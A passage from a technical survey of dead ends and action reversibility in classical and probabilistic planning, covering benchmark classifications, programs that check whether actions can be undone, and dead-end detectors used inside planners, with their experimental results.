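| Rovers | recognised | 0% |
| Trucks | not covered | 97% |
| Woodworking | not covered | 85% |
| Sokoban | not covered | 54% |
| Storage | not covered | 0% |

Sampling found dead ends in Pipesworld, a domain about pumping oil products through pipes, although the 2005 result classifies it as harmless, meaning it has none. That result covers only solvable tasks and has only a proof sketch for this domain. The dead ends might arise because pumping through a longer pipe takes two actions, and when tank space is limited, there may be nowhere to put the oil during the second. Rovers has dead ends, but random walks through the competition tasks never found one.

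The figure for Airport, in which planes taxi to and from runways, is high because random moves soon block the taxiways. A planner that detects most blockages can avoid them, so the high figure does not mean that the domain is hard for planners. Across all 37 domains, the share of sampled dead ends did not help predict whether FF's fast search would solve a task, since always predicting success was more accurate than any rule based on that share.

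Twelve domains in the sample come from the 2006 and 2008 competitions and were not part of the 2005 study. Eight of them had dead ends, compared with 10 of the 30 earlier domains. Such a large change in a few years seems more likely to reflect the organisers' choices than a change in the problems people wanted to solve.

The 2005 study ends with the 2004 competition and the TorchLight study with the 2008 one, but the rules of some later domains are simple enough to place them by hand:

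- In Visitall (2014), a robot has to visit the cells of a grid. Moving back restores everything except the record of visited cells, which only grows, so each move is at-least-invertible and the domain is harmless.
- In Floortile (2014), robots paint floor tiles and cannot step on a painted one. A robot can cut itself off from tiles it still has to paint, which is a dead end.
- In Snake (2018), a snake that grows as it eats can trap itself behind its own body.
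- In the Rubik's Cube domain (2023), one can undo any turn, so solvable tasks have no dead ends.

Four examples do not give a new percentage, but they do show that domains of both sorts have continued to appear.

### What the choice of benchmarks does to the count

Planner design and benchmarks have influenced each other. Hoffmann and Nebel developed FF on tasks from eight domains, all of which appear in the 2005 study, and wrote that this biased the system towards them. By the 2004 competition, 12 of the 13 planners that did not aim for optimal plans used heuristics based on relaxed plans. The competitions also concentrated on solvable tasks, and many domains have no unsolvable tasks in their standard form. Hoffmann points out that whether such a domain has unrecognised dead ends therefore depends partly on how someone extends it to include unsolvable tasks.

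In the 2005 study, whether a transport domain has dead ends depends heavily on what the modeller includes. Of the 13 transport domains, five are undirected, four are harmless and four have unrecognised dead ends. Logistics leaves out fuel, Zenotravel lets planes refuel, and Mystery has fuel that runs out. None of the 13 includes a parcel that breaks or a customer who cancels. The share of benchmarks with dead ends is therefore very weak evidence of how often real deliveries go irreparably wrong, and better reflects which details modellers thought worth including in a test for planners.

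### Probabilistically interesting problems

The competition added a track for probabilistic domains in 2004. According to a blog post by treszkai (2018), the winner was FF-Replan, which ignores the probabilities. It turns the problem into an ordinary planning task, follows the resulting plan, and replans whenever something unexpected happens. FF-Replan did not take part in 2006, but in its developers' own tests it outperformed every planner that did.

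This approach works well as long as mistakes can be repaired. If the planner treats each possible outcome as something it can choose and there are no dead ends, it can always find another plan. Every plan has some chance of going as intended, so the agent eventually reaches the goal, though it may take longer than necessary. With dead ends, the agent may not get another attempt. In the example with the two truck routes, a replanner that minimises cost would take the risky route because its cost is 2 instead of 10, and once the truck is stranded, no plan can reach the goal.

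Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, proposed a test for problems in which reasoning about probabilities can make a difference. Roughly, a problem is probabilistically interesting if

1. more than one course of events leads to the goal;
2. two of these courses start in the same way and then diverge because the same action has different outcomes;
3. the agent can choose between an action that lowers its best remaining chance of reaching the goal and one that does not.

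Only the third condition involves dead ends. It requires dead ends that the agent can at least partly avoid. Without any dead ends, the best chance of reaching the goal is 1 in every state, so no action can lower it. The condition also fails if the agent's choices do not affect the risk of ending up in a dead end. In Hoffmann's classes, by contrast, a single avoidable dead end in one task is enough to move a whole domain out of the harmless class.

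FF-Replan's results suggest that many of the early probabilistic benchmarks would have failed the test. However, FF-Replan may have won some domains only because it could finish them, since planners that computed exact values for every state often ran out of memory on the larger competition tasks.

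## Experiments with programs that check whether an action can be undone

Hoffmann classified benchmark domains by writing a separate proof by hand for each one. A program can run the one-step tests automatically, but these tests miss cases such as the flight in ZenoTravel, which takes three actions to undo. Since 2016, researchers have written programs that also look for longer sequences of actions that undo an action.

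These programs differ mainly in how they avoid going through every state one by one.

### Undoing as planning under uncertainty

Daum and colleagues treat the state before the action as unknown. Right after an action *a*, the facts it added are known to be true, those it deleted are known to be false, and any preconditions it did not delete are known to be still true. Every other fact keeps its earlier value, which could be true or false.

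This is a contingent planning problem, in which the initial state is uncertain and a plan may observe facts and branch on them. The set of states that are still possible is a belief state, and a plan has to work for all of them. The translation has five parts:

1. The initial belief state contains every state that *a* can produce.
2. Each fact *q* that *a* does not touch gets three bookkeeping facts. WasT(*q*) means that *q* was true before *a*, WasF(*q*) means that it was false, and Ok(*q*) means that *q* now has its old value. Every Ok fact starts out true, because *a* left these facts alone.
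3. Every action in the domain gets extra effects that keep Ok up to date. An action that makes *q* true also makes Ok(*q*) true if WasT(*q*) holds, and false if WasF(*q*) holds. An action that makes *q* false does the opposite.
4. For each untouched fact, there is an action that observes its current value.
5. The goal is to make all of *a*'s preconditions true again, with every Ok fact true.

In the earlier example with the facts *p* and *q*, action *a* needs *p* and deletes it, *b* adds both *p* and *q*, and *c* adds *p* and deletes *q*. Action *a* leaves only *q* untouched, so the belief state contains two states, and the goal is to have *p* and Ok(*q*) true in both.

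| Steps after *a* | If *q* was true before *a* | If *q* was false before *a* |
|---|---|---|
| none | *p* missing, Ok | *p* missing, Ok |
| *b* | *p* restored, Ok | *p* restored, not Ok |
| *c* | *p* restored, not Ok | *p* restored, Ok |
| observe *q*, then *b* if true and *c* if false | *p* restored, Ok | *p* restored, Ok |

Only the last plan reaches the goal in both columns, so it proves that *a* is undoable in every state.

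Some facts need different treatment because *a* overwrites them. Loading a package makes "package in truck" true without requiring it to be false beforehand, so the old value can't be recovered from the state after loading. Daum and colleagues create a separate planning task for each combination of old values, which means 2ⁿ tasks for *n* overwritten facts, though *n* is usually small. Loading gives two tasks. Unloading solves the one in which the package was only at A, but the one in which it was also in the truck has no solution. They proved that an action is universally undoable exactly when all its tasks have solutions.

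The second loading task concerns an impossible state, and adding the invariant "no package is both at a place and in a truck" to the initial belief state removes it. With invariants, a solution still proves that the action can be undone in every reachable state, but the lack of a solution does not prove the opposite, because the remaining states may still include unreachable ones.

Checking for rectifiability is simpler because rectifiability allows extra facts to be true afterwards. The WasF facts are unnecessary, and one task is enough for all the overwritten facts. Its goal is for all of them to be true at the end, which is the strictest goal possible for any earlier state. In the example, *b* alone now solves the task without observing anything, because it restores *p* and never deletes *q*.

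Branching may still be necessary. If *b* required *q* instead of adding it, *b* would work only where *q* was true, and *c* would work only where *q* was false.

### Results on competition domains

Daum and colleagues tested rectifiability on the STRIPS domains of the planning competitions from 1998 to 2014. They used four instances of each domain, from the smallest to the largest. They first set aside every ground action that one further action can rectify, then randomly chose 50 of the remaining ground actions for each schema. This produced 48,800 contingent planning tasks. They mainly used the planner Contingent-FF, an extension of FF, and limited each task to 10 minutes and 4 GB.

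They count 35 domains but list Miconic, the lift domain, twice, both among the domains where the one-step test covers every action and among those where the planner found longer undo plans. In their detailed results, the one-step test covered none of Miconic's "depart" actions, and the planner found undo plans for all of those it tried, with three actions on average. Miconic therefore belongs only in the second group, and they name only 34 different domains.

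| Result | Domains |
|---|---|
| One-step test covers every action | 8, including Logistics and Gripper |
| Planner found undo plans | 4: Miconic, Satellite, Scanalyzer, Zenotravel |
| Planner refuted many actions | 17, including Sokoban, Floortile and Freecell |
| Little or nothing beyond the one-step test | 4: Mprime, Tetris, two versions of Pipesworld |
| Tasks too large for the planner to read | 1: Tidybot |

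Daum and colleagues group the results for the actions that the one-step test left undecided into 60 entries, each covering one action schema or a few similar ones. The planner decided all the sampled actions in 22 entries, some in 25 and none in 13. Only seven entries contain any undo plans, so most of the decisions were refutations.

The planner found most undo plans in under a second. The exceptions were in Satellite, where it took over four minutes to find the plan that undoes switching off an instrument. That plan contains 20 ordinary actions and 6 observations because it has to work for every direction the satellite may point. The planner found such plans in only one of the four Satellite instances.

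Refutations came about in three ways:

- Preprocessing accounted for 52 percent, in 0.1 seconds on average. It checks whether the goal is reachable in the delete relaxation even if all untouched facts are true. In NoMystery, where trucks have a limited supply of fuel, this step refuted every drive it was tried on, presumably because no action restores the fuel.
- The heuristic value of the initial belief state accounted for 47 percent, in about 6 seconds on average. It is infinite if the relaxed goal is unreachable for at least one combination of untouched facts. Suppose that the only way to restore *p* requires *q*, and no action can make *q* true. Preprocessing misses the problem because it assumes that *q* is true, but the heuristic detects it.
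- Search accounted for the remaining 1 percent, in 31 seconds on average.

The first two methods cannot show that an undo plan restores *p* only by making an Ok fact false, because an Ok fact that starts out true stays true in the delete relaxation. Showing that an action cannot be undone for this reason requires a search through belief states, which rarely finished within 10 minutes. This probably explains many of the undecided cases.

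Checking all states directly would have been unrealistic. Even after removing facts that could not matter to the undo plan, an average of 174 untouched facts remained. The average was 93 in the cases the planner decided, and 93 facts have about 10²⁸ combinations of values.

### What a refutation proves

Refutations can be misleading, as in GED, a domain about rearranging genomes by cutting and splicing. Every GED action can be undone in every reachable state, but the planner refuted many of them, including all the sampled "begin-cut" actions. The invariants it was given were pairs of facts that exclude each other and groups of facts of which exactly one is true. These did not rule out all the unreachable states, and the planner correctly found that there was no way back from some of them.

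A refutation can also be correct for reachable states without showing whether the action can be undone in a particular one. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes stones around a maze, the planner refuted every push in the sample. A player can often undo a push by walking round the stone and pushing it back, but not if a wall or another stone is in the way. The test checks whether the action is rectifiable in every state, so a single state where it is not is enough for a refutation.

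An undo plan proves that the action can be undone in every reachable state. Someone who wants to allow only reversible actions can therefore rely on these results, but a list of the actions the method labels irreversible would include many that are reversible. On a much smaller model of cloud operations, the same method classified every action correctly.

### Partial answers

For Sokoban, it would be more useful to know in which states a push can be undone. Daum and colleagues tried to learn this by adding a give-up action that reaches the goal from any state but carries a high penalty *C*. The optimal plan should then give up only in states where the push cannot be undone.

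This depends on how one calculates the cost of a plan with branches. If the cost is the sum or the maximum over all branches, a plan that has to give up anywhere costs at least *C*, so the cheapest choice is to give up at once. Daum and colleagues therefore take the average. Suppose that a plan observes one fact, undoes the action in *n* steps in one case and gives up in the other. If all other actions cost 1, the plan costs

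1 + ½*n* + ½*C*,

which is less than *C* only if *C* > *n* + 2.

With ten facts, eight of them untouched, the formula for undo tasks gives *C* = 261,121 as the value that guarantees the right answer. The planner has to examine every plan that costs less than *C* before it gives up, so large values made the search infeasible, and the experiments used *C* = 3 instead. By the formula above, a plan with one observation and one undo step then costs the same as giving up, and longer undo sequences cost more. The planner still found partial plans for one schema in each of five domains. Four of these plans made one observation and solved one of two cases, and the fifth, in Woodworking, made two observations and solved three of four.

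Other planners did not do much better. CLG, which translates contingent planning into classical planning, decided more actions than Contingent-FF for only one schema, and a bug sometimes made it return invalid undo plans. SDR, which interleaves planning with simulated execution from one chosen state, found partial plans in four domains. Of the 19 other domains where partial plans would have been useful, it failed to run in seven, ran out of time or memory in eight, and got stuck in four because there was no way back from the chosen state. Daum and colleagues consider partial undoability the most useful question in practice and the main one still to solve.

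### Finding the condition along with the plan

An algorithm that Morak and colleagues published in 2020 builds one fixed reverse plan and works out the states in which that plan succeeds. Chrpa and colleagues restated it in 2021 for the format in which each variable has one value at a time.

The algorithm keeps two lists of variable values. One, *I*, contains what must have been true before the action, and starts with the action's preconditions. The other, *S*, contains what is certain to be true now, and starts with what must hold right after the action. The algorithm then repeats three steps until *S* contains everything in *I*:

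1. Choose an action whose preconditions do not contradict *S*.
2. If the action needs a particular value of a variable that has not come up yet, add that value to *I*.
3. Update *S* with the action's effects.

At the end, the facts in *S* form the condition φ, and the chosen actions form a reverse plan that works in every state where φ is true. If no choice of actions produces such a plan, the original action is universally irreversible.

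Different choices lead to different conditions. For switching off an instrument in Satellite, two runs might go as follows:

| Chosen actions | Condition on the original state |
|---|---|
| switch on | the instrument was on and uncalibrated |
| turn to the calibration target, switch on, calibrate, turn back to direction D | the instrument was on and calibrated, and the satellite pointed in direction D |

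The first run stops after one action because *I* requires only that the instrument be on again. Switching the instrument on deletes its calibration, so the plan restores the original state only if the instrument was uncalibrated. In the second run, the satellite first turns away, which adds the direction D to *I*, so the algorithm continues until the satellite points in direction D again. Each further direction needs another plan, whereas Daum and colleagues' single plan branches on the direction.

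The algorithm does not specify how to choose the actions, so a program based on it has to try many sequences and avoid loops. The 2021 paper proves properties of the algorithm but does not measure its speed.

The printed version of the algorithm also appears to contain a mistake. In Chrpa and colleagues' own example, a truck can drive only to a free place and returns from B to A through C, but the algorithm misses this reverse plan. The last drive requires A to be free, and the algorithm records this as a condition on the original state, although A is free only because the truck has left it. This would be fixed if the algorithm added a value to *I* only when no earlier step had set that variable.

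An agent can check the condition before acting, but if it is false, another reverse plan may still exist.

### Logic programs

Faber and colleagues use general-purpose solvers for logic programs to search for reverse plans. In answer set programming (ASP), the user describes a problem as rules, and a solver computes "answer sets", each of which is one solution. Here, the rules choose one action for each step up to a fixed length, track which facts are true, and reject any sequence that does not restore the original state. Each answer set is a reverse plan. If there is none, the action has no reverse plan of that length, but it may have a longer one.

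A program that checks universal uniform reversibility is fairly simple, because a reverse plan can involve only facts from the action's preconditions, so one starting state represents all the others. For other sets of states, the solver has to find one sequence that works from every state in the set, and ordinary ASP can express this requirement only indirectly. Faber and colleagues therefore wrote a simple and a general version in both ASP and epistemic logic programming, an extension of ASP in which rules can refer to what is true in all answer sets.

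A year later, *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set Programming with Quantifiers* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2022) used another extension, which lets programmers write "there is a sequence such that for every state" in that order. The paper compared this approach with ordinary ASP but described the results as preliminary, and the solver was still a prototype.

The 2021 experiments used artificial domains of increasing size, the largest with at least 200 facts. In each domain, one action deletes a series of facts that can only be restored one at a time in a fixed order. Each added fact makes the reverse plan longer, so these domains are a good test of how well each encoding handles long plans. However, they are a poor guide to typical actions. Outside the Satellite domain, the reverse plans that Daum and colleagues found had between three and four actions on average, and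 their difficulty came from the number of possible starting states, not from their length.

### Actions with several outcomes

Med and colleagues check actions whose outcome is uncertain by translating the question into ordinary planning tasks that mention only a few variables. Their program looks for a universal uniform reverse policy, meaning one policy that undoes the action in every state, and proceeds as follows:

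1. It checks whether the action changes any variable that its preconditions do not mention. If so, two different states can lead to the same result, so no single policy can guarantee a return to both. Strong universal uniform reversibility is then impossible, and the program skips to step 4.
2. For weak reversibility, it creates one classical planning task per outcome, using only the variables in the preconditions. The planner may choose the outcome of each action, since weak reversibility requires only a chance of success. The action passes if every task has a plan.
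3. If the action passes, the program tests for strong reversibility by creating one FOND task per outcome, in which the planner can no longer choose what happens. The policies for the different outcomes must not share any states, so that the program can merge them safely.
4. If the action fails step 1 or 2, the program applies the projection test for irreversibility to each outcome, keeping only the variables that the original action mentions. If there is no way back from one of the outcomes, the action is universally irreversible.

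In one example, loading and unloading a package can each fail and leave the package where it was. If loading fails, nothing needs undoing. If it succeeds, the classical planner finds the plan "unload", and the FOND planner finds the policy "unload until it works". Loading is therefore both weakly and strongly reversible.

Med and colleagues tested the program on one instance from each of 20 FOND domains, with 1,859 ground actions in total. The counts for each domain add up as follows:

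| Result | Actions | Share of all actions | Average share per domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly reversible by one policy in all states | 888 | 47.8% | 34.8% |
| Universally irreversible | 159 | 8.6% | 33.5% |
| Undecided | 812 | 43.7% | 31.7% |

The last two columns differ because the domains vary in size. Climber has three actions, all irreversible, and Zenotravel has 740, including 504 of the 888 reversible ones, but both count equally in the average per domain. Med and colleagues report that their program classified an average of 68.30 percent of actions per domain and 56.32 percent of all actions. Both figures depend on the domains and instances they chose, so neither is an estimate of how often actions in general are reversible.

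Of the 888 weakly reversible actions, 885 also passed the strong test. For the other three, the planner found a strong policy for each outcome, but the policies shared states and the program did not merge them. These three must also be strongly reversible, because each action's policies all lead to the same state, and starting points that each have a strong policy to the same goal can always share one policy. In each state, the shared policy selects an action that never leads to a state without a strong policy and that may shorten the distance to the goal. The planner would have found such a policy if it had been given a single FOND task with all the outcomes as possible starting points.

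The undecided actions are a bigger gap. Step 1 rules out strong universal uniform reversibility for 598 of the 812, but they may still be reversible using a different policy in each state. In Blocksworld, 185 of 190 actions are in this group. In Tireworld, the program left 45 of 52 actions undecided, and Med and colleagues note that the irreversibility test missed some actions there.

The tests took an average of 156 milliseconds for weak reversibility, 48 for strong reversibility and 186 for irreversibility, and none took longer than 0.72 seconds. Ignoring most variables saves time, but it also leaves the program unable to decide whether many actions can be undone.

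### Limits on the cost of recovery

Canonaco and colleagues build on these tests by asking whether an agent can undo an action within a budget *k*. An action is *k*-bounded weakly reversible if each outcome has a way back costing at most *k*, and *k*-bounded strongly reversible if a policy returns at a cost of at most *k* whatever happens. To find the smallest *k* for weak reversibility, they replace the classical planner with one that finds the cheapest plans. For strong reversibility, they search for the policy with the lowest worst-case cost.

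To reject a budget *k* quickly, the programs use a lower bound on the cost of the cheapest way back. If this bound exceeds *k*, the action cannot be *k*-bounded reversible, and no further search is needed.

In their shopping example, adding an item to the cart is 1-bounded strongly reversible. If the action succeeds, the agent can remove the item, and if the item has become unavailable, one new search restores the earlier state. Placing the order has a weak budget of 12 but, for the reason given earlier, no finite strong budget.

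### Choosing between the checkers

These programs answer different questions, so a percentage from one is not comparable with a percentage from another.

| Method | Question it answers | Main gap | Evidence on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent planning | Is there a way back from every state, possibly a different one for each? | Refutations may rest on unreachable states | Fast for most undo plans, but often undecided after 10 minutes |
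| Partial-state algorithm | In which states does this fixed plan work? | Plans that branch | None in the 2021 paper |
| Logic programs | Does one sequence of a given length work in all the chosen states? | Longer plans and plans that branch | Artificial domains only |
| Classical and FOND planning | Does one policy work in all states, or is there no way back at all? | Actions between these extremes | Under a second, on one instance per domain |

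Contingent planning took minutes to establish that switching off a satellite's instrument can be undone. The method of Med and colleagues cannot establish this, because calibration depends on the satellite's direction, which the preconditions for switching off do not include. Their method would be the better choice for thousands of simple actions, and a user could pass any actions it left undecided to a slower checker. None of these experiments tested this combination.

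All four methods check one ground action at a time. Daum and colleagues used action schemas to keep their planning tasks small, but each task tests only one ground action. For universal uniform reversibility, a 2026 theorem by Morak and colleagues would let a checker test one ground action per schema instead of, for example, all 740 in Med and colleagues' Zenotravel instance. Morak and colleagues list programs that decide the reversibility of schemas as future work, so there are no measurements yet.

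## Experiments with dead-end detectors inside planners

The programs in the last section analyze each action once and can spend minutes on it. To avoid dead ends, a planner has to check states, and one search may generate millions of them. At a tenth of a second per state, checking a million would take more than a day. Planners therefore use quick tests that find some dead ends and miss others, and the experiments mostly measure whether such a test saves more time than it takes.

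### When an infinite estimate is a proof

Many heuristics estimate the distance to the goal by solving a simplified version of the task. If the simplified task has no solution from some state, the heuristic returns infinity and the planner prunes the state, meaning it does not search beyond that state. Pruning is safe if every plan for the original task also solves the simplified one, because a state with no solution in the simplified task then has none in the original.

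The delete relaxation meets this condition, since leaving facts true never blocks an action in STRIPS. In the task with two one-way roads, a program can collect every fact that could become true in the relaxed task, starting from the state with "truck at B" and "package at A". The action drive(B,C) adds "truck at C". No other action applies, because loading at A needs the truck at A. The collection ends without the goal "package at C", so the heuristic returns infinity. Each round adds at least one fact, so the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of facts.

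Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2016), in *Towards Clause-Learning State Space Search*, require every dead-end detector to be sound, meaning that it never flags a state from which the goal is reachable. Such a state could lie on the only path to the goal. A sound detector may still overlook a dead end, which only slows the search.

Not all heuristics detect dead ends soundly. Helmert (2006), in *The Fast Downward Planning System*, describes one that breaks a task into small subproblems, each about one variable and the variables it depends on. Where the dependencies form a cycle, the heuristic drops some preconditions, which only makes the task easier and so cannot create a false dead end. But even these subproblems are NP-complete, so Fast Downward uses an incomplete algorithm that can miss existing solutions. An infinite value may then mean only that the algorithm failed. Helmert writes that these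 shortcomings are theoretical and never caused a failure in practice. Still, if a planner prunes on such values and runs out of states, it has not proved the task unsolvable until it confirms with a sound test that the pruned states are dead ends.

### One unit of fuel

As an earlier fuel example showed, the delete relaxation can miss dead ends caused by running out of a resource. Suppose every drive needs the fact "has fuel" and deletes it, and no action adds it. The truck and the package are at A, the truck has fuel, and the goal is again to have the package at C, two roads away. The truck can get only as far as B, so the initial state is a dead end. The relaxed task ignores deletes, so "has fuel" stays true after the first drive. Load, drive, drive and unload is therefore a relaxed plan, and *h*⁺ is 4, the same as with unlimited fuel.

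Critical-path heuristics can detect this. They assume that reaching a set of facts *G* is only as hard as reaching its hardest subset of at most *m* facts. For a state *s*, the heuristic *h*ᵐ is the solution of

- *h*(*s*,*G*) = 0 if *G* ⊆ *s*;
- *h*(*s*,*G*) = 1 + minₐ *h*(*s*,*R*(*G*,*a*)) if *G* has at most *m* facts;
- *h*(*s*,*G*) = the maximum of *h*(*s*,*G*′) over all subsets *G*′ with at most *m* facts, otherwise.

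Here *R*(*G*,*a*) = (*G* − add(*a*)) ∪ pre(*a*) contains what must be true before action *a* for *G* to be true after it. The minimum covers only actions that add some fact in *G* and delete none, and it is infinite if there are no such actions. With *m* = 1, the value is infinite in exactly the states where the delete relaxation has no solution. With *m* = 2, the fuel task works out as follows:

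1. Only unload(C) adds "package at C", and it needs the pair "truck at C" and "package in truck".
2. To get that pair, the truck has to drive from B to C with the package aboard, which needs "truck at B", "has fuel" and "package in truck". (Loading at C would also put the package in the truck, but the package would already have to be at C.)
3. Three facts are more than two, so the heuristic looks at the pairs among them. One is "truck at B" and "has fuel". Only drive(A,B) makes the first fact true, and it deletes the second, which no action restores.

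No action can produce this pair, so its value is infinite, and so is the value of everything that depends on it, up to the goal.

If *m* is large enough, *h*ᵐ finds every dead end, but the computation grows steeply with *m*. A task with 100 facts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Steinmetz and Hoffmann call the computation reasonably fast for *m* = 1, slow for *m* = 2 and mostly infeasible for *m* = 3.

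### Projections onto a few variables

The projections used to test reversibility, which ignore all but a few variables, can also reveal dead ends, because a task has no plan if one of its projections has none. *Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency* (Bäckström, Jonsson and Ståhlberg, 2013) uses this fact in a simple program that checks every projection onto one variable, then onto two, and so on up to a chosen number *k*.

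The fuel task has three variables, for the truck, the package and the tank. Every projection onto one or two of them has a plan. Without the tank, the truck can drive any distance, and without the truck's position, the package can be loaded at A and unloaded at C with no driving. The three variables together have 24 combinations of values, and the task has no plan. Adding nine more packages raises the number of combinations in the full task to about 6.3 million, but checking the same 24 is still enough to prove it unsolvable.

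Bäckström and colleagues tried the program on six unsolvable tasks of their own. It proved all six unsolvable, one of them only at *k* = 7. The critical-path heuristics with *m* from 1 to 5 together proved four, and a method called iPDB, which picks its projections more selectively, proved three but was faster on those. Of the ordinary planners, FF proved none of the tasks unsolvable, and LAMA and two versions of Fast Downward proved only one, a maze with locked rooms. They took 17 to 25 minutes on it, while a search without a heuristic took 10 seconds. On tasks without a plan, these planners' heuristics seem to have taken more time than they saved.

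The method can also miss very simple dead ends. One example is a ring of switches, all off, where each can be turned on only if the one before it is on, and the goal is to turn on one of them. No action applies, so the delete relaxation immediately gives infinity. But if a projection drops any switch, the next one loses its precondition and can be turned on, followed by the ones after it, so only the projection onto all the switches detects the dead end.

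Knowing which facts exclude each other helps the program find a contradiction in smaller projections. In tasks whose goal requires block A on block B and B on A, the program needed six variables without this information and three with it. It handled 64 blocks in about five minutes with the information but ran out of memory at eight blocks without it.

A planner can solve a few projections before search and store the result for each combination of values in a table, called a pattern database. During search, it can test a state by looking up a few entries.

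### Merging variables and shrinking the result

Merge-and-shrink heuristics use every variable. They combine the variables one at a time and keep the growing state space small by treating several of its states as one. If the aim is to estimate distance, lumping together a state near the goal and one far from it loses information. Hoffmann, Kissmann and Torralba (2014), in *"Distance"? Who Cares?*, observed that a dead-end detector can ignore distance and therefore lump together many more states.

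In the truck task with the extra road from C to A and no fuel limit, for example, the truck can always get from any place to any other. Its position affects how long a delivery takes but not whether it is possible, so the program can treat all three positions as one. Hoffmann and colleagues proved that if a program uses only this and several similar kinds of lumping, its final heuristic recognises every dead end. When the state space still grows too large, approximate variants lump more states together and may miss some dead ends.

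Hoffmann and colleagues collected 183 unsolvable tasks from eight domains and gave each method 30 minutes and 4 GB per task.

| Method | Tasks proved unsolvable |
|---|---|
| Consistency checking | 39 |
| Search without a heuristic | 66 |
| Search with the delete relaxation | 78 |
| Best search with compressed sets of states | 98 |
| Earlier merge-and-shrink, with the new merging order | 108 |
| Best new merge-and-shrink variants | 119 |

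Consistency checking had solved all of its developers' own examples but did much worse than plain search here. Hoffmann and colleagues left out two of that earlier study's domains, partly because computing *h*² once for the initial state was enough to solve them. Changing only the variable merging order raised the number of tasks solved by the earlier version of merge-and-shrink from 98 to 108, so the gain over previous work came from practical tuning as well as from the new theory.

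How much each detector reduces the number of states the search expands also depends on the domain. In Bottleneck, agents cross a grid where each cell becomes impassable once visited. On the nine tasks that all the compared methods solved, the delete relaxation reduced expansions by a median factor of about 1,800, one approximate merge-and-shrink heuristic by 2.7, and the two together by about 28,000. In TPP, where a buyer has a limited budget, the factors on four tasks were 50 for the delete relaxation and about 4,450 for merge-and-shrink. In peg solitaire, the merge-and-shrink heuristic barely reduced expansions.

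### Traps

Lipovetzky and colleagues do most of the computation before the search, when they look for traps. A trap is a set of states that contains no goal state and that no action leads out of. In the task with two one-way roads, the states with the package at A and the truck at B or C form a trap, because the truck can drive from B to C but never back to A, and the package cannot move without it. Once a program has this description, it can test whether a state is in the trap by checking only two facts.

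The program finds traps made of combinations of at most *k* facts. For the truck task and *k* = 2, it proceeds as follows:

1. It lists every combination of one or two facts that cannot be true together with the goal. There are three single facts ("package at A", "package at B" and "package in truck") and nine pairs of one of these with a position of the truck.
2. It strikes out a combination if some action that might apply there can lead to a situation that no remaining combination covers. "Package in truck" goes first, because unloading at C reaches the goal. "Package in truck" with "truck at C" goes for the same reason, then the pairs with the truck at B and at A, from which the truck can drive on.
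3. It repeats the second step until nothing changes. "Package at A" goes because the truck might be there to load it, and "package at B" likewise.

The three remaining pairs are exactly the example's dead ends: package at A with truck at B, package at A with truck at C, and package at B with truck at C.

The delete relaxation recognises these too, but the two methods do not always find the same dead ends. Suppose two counters start at 1 and the goal is to have both at 3. Actions raise either counter by 1, but raising one to 3 resets the other to 1. The delete relaxation ignores the resets and finds a plan. The trap program finds that the states where at least one counter is below 3 form a trap, because every action that brings one counter to 3 resets the other to 1. In peg solitaire, the program found no traps with one or two facts, while both *h*¹ and *h*² detected dead ends.

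In eight domains, Lipovetzky and colleagues ran breadth-first search with each detector, expanding the same 10,000 states each time. In Trucks, computing *h*² for every state took 346 seconds and pruned 18,688 states, while single-fact traps pruned 18,650 states in 0.8 seconds, including the time to find the traps. In Floortile, traps of up to two facts were faster than *h*² and pruned more states (9,549 against 7,777). With these traps, breadth-first search solved 8 of the 20 Floortile tasks, but it solved none without traps or with only single-fact traps.

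Finding larger traps can take too long, though. In Airport, traps of up to two facts reduced the number of tasks solved from 18 to 15, because finding them used up the time. Over all eight domains, breadth-first search solved 51 tasks alone and 70 with either size of trap. An optimal planner with a strong heuristic solved 73 tasks alone and 85 with single-fact traps, but only 75 with traps of up to two facts (counting domain by domain).

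### Learning when the search exhausts a region

All the detectors described so far are finished before the search begins. Steinmetz and Hoffmann's 2016 method improves its detector during the search, using the dead ends the search finds. It starts with the equivalent of *h*¹, which tracks single facts, and adds larger combinations of facts only as needed.

In their example, a truck at A has two units of fuel, with roads from A to B and from A to C in both directions. One package has to go from B to C and another from C to B. The first package alone needs three drives, so the task is unsolvable, but *h*¹ does not recognise this. The search then proceeds as follows:

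- The truck drives to B, loads the first package and returns to A with an empty tank. No drive is possible any more, which *h*¹ recognises.
- The search has now tried everything from the states with the truck at B and one unit of fuel. These are dead ends, although *h*¹ gives them finite values.
- The program works backwards from the goal and looks for a small combination of facts that the plan needs but these states can never reach. It finds "truck at A with one unit of fuel". A truck at B with one unit can get back to A only on an empty tank.
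- The program adds this pair to those the heuristic tracks. The states at B now get the value infinity. So does the state where the truck drove to C first, because from there too it would have to pass through A with one unit left.

The search therefore never explores the second branch. The task has 14 facts, which form 91 possible pairs, and the program needed to track only one of those pairs.

Most searches can revisit earlier states, so a program cannot call a state a dead end just because its immediate successors appear to be dead ends. If two dead ends lead to each other, neither could be identified before the other. Steinmetz and Hoffmann's program therefore waits until the search has expanded every state reachable from a given one, apart from those the detector has already pruned. It then refines the detector for the whole group and proves that every state in the group now gets the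 value infinity. Depth-first search completes such groups early, while other search orders often produced too few groups for the detector to learn much.

Tracking more combinations makes the heuristic slower, so the program also learns simple conditions that every state that can still reach the goal must satisfy. In the example, one such condition is that the truck is at A or C, or has two units of fuel, or the first package has arrived at C. The program checks these conditions first and computes the heuristic only for states that satisfy all of them.

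Steinmetz and Hoffmann tested the method on NoMystery, Rovers and TPP, three domains with limited resources. They varied the budget from 0.5 to 1.4 times the minimum a plan needs.

| Domain | Tasks | Solved without learning | Solved with learning | Typical reduction in states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoMystery | 300 | 52 | 184 | 412-fold |
| Rovers | 300 | 12 | 208 | 681-fold |
| TPP | 50 | 17 | 25 | 34-fold |

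The reductions are geometric means over tasks that both versions solved, so they exclude tasks solved only with learning. The search was otherwise identical, so the whole difference comes from learned knowledge that also applied to states outside the region where the program learned it. The results were mixed against other methods. Two merge-and-shrink variants solved 251 and 253 NoMystery tasks, many more than the search with learning, but only 147 and 126 Rovers tasks. In several domains without such tight budgets, learning reduced the search substantially but took more time than it saved.

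### Learning traps

Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2017), in *Search and Learn*, combined this idea with traps. Finding traps in advance requires choosing which combinations of facts to consider, and checking every combination is feasible only for very small sizes. A planner that waits until the search has exhausted a region can build the trap from the states in that region.

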